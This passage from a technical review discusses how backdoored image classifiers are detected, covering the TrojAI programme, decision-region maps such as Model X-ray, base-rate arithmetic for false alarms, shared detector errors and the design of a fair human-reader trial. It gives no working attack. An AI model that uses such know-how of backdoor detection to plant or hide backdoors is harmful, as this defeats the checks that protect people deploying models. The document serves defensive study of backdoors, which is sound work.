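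### Whether a visual method took part

According to Reese and colleagues, the programme settled on detecting backdoors by looking for anomalies in a model's weights and by reconstructing its trigger. Neither method requires a picture of the decision regions. A person reading such pictures couldn't have taken part, because the entries had to run automatically. The organisers considered sending the hidden models to the teams, but decided against it because people could then have solved the problem by hand. Human inspection of a model's inputs and outputs was outside the programme's scope.

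A score computed from decision-region slices would have suited TrojAI's format, since it needs no human judgement and only a small set of clean images. However, Su and colleagues tested Model X-ray on their own models and BackdoorBench's, not on TrojAI's.

The organisers drew a different kind of picture, a diagram of a network's computing units. They coloured each unit by how many of its possible outputs it used for a given class, then compared clean and poisoned classes. They used these diagrams to explain models whose status they already knew. They also made a browser tool for small networks that classify points with two coordinates, where a flat picture can show the whole input space without projection. Even there, they looked for the backdoor with a numerical measure of how efficiently each layer encodes a class.

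### When backdoors are rare

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The share among models that companies actually download is unknown, but it is probably much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models have backdoors, and that a test detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
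| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, about 8%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 models had backdoors, the same test would produce 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if π is the share of models with backdoors, s the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

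πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.01 and s = 0.9, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. HTell, the detector that feeds random features into the last part of a network, had a detection rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%. If these rates held for the 1,000 models in the example, it would flag about 10 backdoored models and 21 clean ones, so roughly a third of its alarms would be correct.

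AUROC doesn't change with the share of backdoored models, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.924, a threshold that catches 90% of the backdoored models also flags about 23% of the clean ones. In the example, this gives 9 correct alarms and about 226 false ones.

The test in the table would still be useful for screening. A defender would have 108 models to examine closely instead of 1,000, and only one of the 892 unflagged models would have a backdoor. But one alarm would not justify accusing a supplier of sabotage. Nor would a suspicious shape that a person sees on a map, because nobody has measured the false positive rate of human readers.

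It takes many clean models to show that false alarms are rare. If a test flags none of n clean models, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For the 20 clean models in each setting of Su and colleagues' main experiment, a more exact calculation gives 14%. A test that flagged none of those 20 could therefore still flag 138 of the 990 clean models in the example. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

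A second test can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Running another test with the same rates on the 108 flagged models would leave about 8 backdoored and 10 clean models flagged, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be right. But if both tests react to the same natural triggers, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

TrojAI results give some evidence that detectors make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues took the best entry from each sufficiently accurate team and measured the share of clean models that at least half of these entries got wrong. It was 14%, 3%, 8% and 4% in the first four image rounds, and 1% in September 2022. If six detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models at random, at least three would agree on about 1.6% of them. The early figures are mostly well above this, although weaker detectors could explain part of the difference.

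In the fourth round, stronger adversarial training was the only setting that clearly distinguished these models from other clean ones. The organisers had used adversarial training to make backdoors easier to tell from ordinary adversarial examples. This precaution may have caused some of the false alarms, though they stress that they haven't established a cause. Two decision maps of the same model could similarly share mistakes.

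### People as readers

Machado and colleagues left a controlled study to future work, and it doesn't seem to have appeared. They expected readers to need some training to interpret the extra layers. Ma and colleagues demonstrated their tool for poisoned data with two case studies, but these don't test whether a reader could discover an attack, because the tool's user runs the attack.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) is the closest controlled experiment. It tested whether seeing similar images helps people predict a classifier's answers. The 149 participants each saw 60 images in three blocks of 20. One group saw each image alone, while the other also saw its four nearest neighbours on a t-SNE plane. For each image, participants predicted the classifier's answer, gave their own, explained their prediction and rated their confidence.

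Schulz and colleagues found their backdoor in a related way, by looking at the images near a suspicious point. But the participants saw neighbouring images, not the map itself, and nobody asked them to look for an attack. Most were also beginners, and 66% had no experience with image classifiers. Trained security analysts might do better at a similar task, or they might see more meaningless patterns.

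*TopoMap* (2025) describes a study of whether people can distinguish groups on a map of test images. In each of the questionnaire's 15 tasks, participants sorted ten images into two clusters from the map. The pairs of clusters came from the top, middle and bottom of a list ranked by how well a neural network could tell them apart, so the tasks ranged from easy to hard. The study compared participants' accuracy with the network's and recorded how difficult participants found each task. A test of attack detection could use this design to show whether readers fail only on cases that are also hard for a numerical method.

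The participants in the LCIP experiment judged whether animal faces were real and didn't read a decision map either. None of these experiments measures how often people find an attack on a decision map, or how often they see one that isn't there. Model X-ray's AUROC measures only how well a program detects attacks. People might do worse because they can't estimate areas as precisely, or better because they also notice shapes.

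### A fair trial

A fair trial would use clean and backdoored models of the same design, trained on the same task in the same way. Otherwise, readers might learn to recognise a large network or a particular training method rather than a backdoor. The trial should also include attacks that its designers didn't use while developing the map, since TrojAI's detectors often failed when the models changed.

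The readers shouldn't know which models have backdoors or how many do. If they knew that half did, they would have a reason to flag half. The pictures mustn't mark attacked points with a special colour or a larger circle, as several demonstrations did. The organisers should also fix the threshold and the drawing settings before they see any results. In DeepView, for example, λ affects whether an adversarial image appears as an island, so anyone able to change it afterwards could choose the most convincing picture.

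Several training seeds would show how much clean models vary, and several projections would show which shapes depend on the drawing method. Finally, the readers should compete with a simple number calculated from the same models. This table shows how far existing work meets these conditions:

| Condition | Schulz and colleagues | Machado and colleagues | Su and colleagues | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
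| Matched clean models | No | Partly: a map from before the attack, but none after clean retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks unseen during design | No | No | Mostly no: the seven main attacks also appear in the pictures that inspired the method | Partly: hidden models, but public examples from the same round |
| Readers who don't know the answer | No | No | No readers | No readers, but the programs didn't have the answers |
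| Threshold fixed in advance | No | No | Yes, in the test on BackdoorBench's models | Not needed for AUROC |
| Several seeds and projections | No | No | Several seeds and 20 slices per model; no projection needed | Several seeds; no pictures |
| Numerical baseline | No | Partly: estimated distances, but no error counts | Yes, three older detectors | Yes, competing detectors |

The trial could use some of the many models that TrojAI's organisers have released. Readers could rate how suspicious each model looks on a scale from 1 to 5, which is enough to calculate an AUROC. With 50 clean and 50 backdoored models and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard error for one reader would be about 0.04. Twenty slices of the same model would count as one case, because they all come from one training run.

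As a simple baseline for slices, a program could feed each model 10,000 images of random noise and record the largest share assigned to any one class. Model X-ray's scores ignore the shape of the regions, so this might work about as well without a picture. It would also need matched clean models. A separate round could then include an attacker who knows how the maps work.

To measure what the map adds, the organisers could divide the readers into three groups and give one the map, one the numerical score and one both. If the readers with both do no better than those with the score alone, the map doesn't improve detection. It might still help people work out what caused an alarm, which the organisers could test separately by asking readers to name the target class or describe the trigger.
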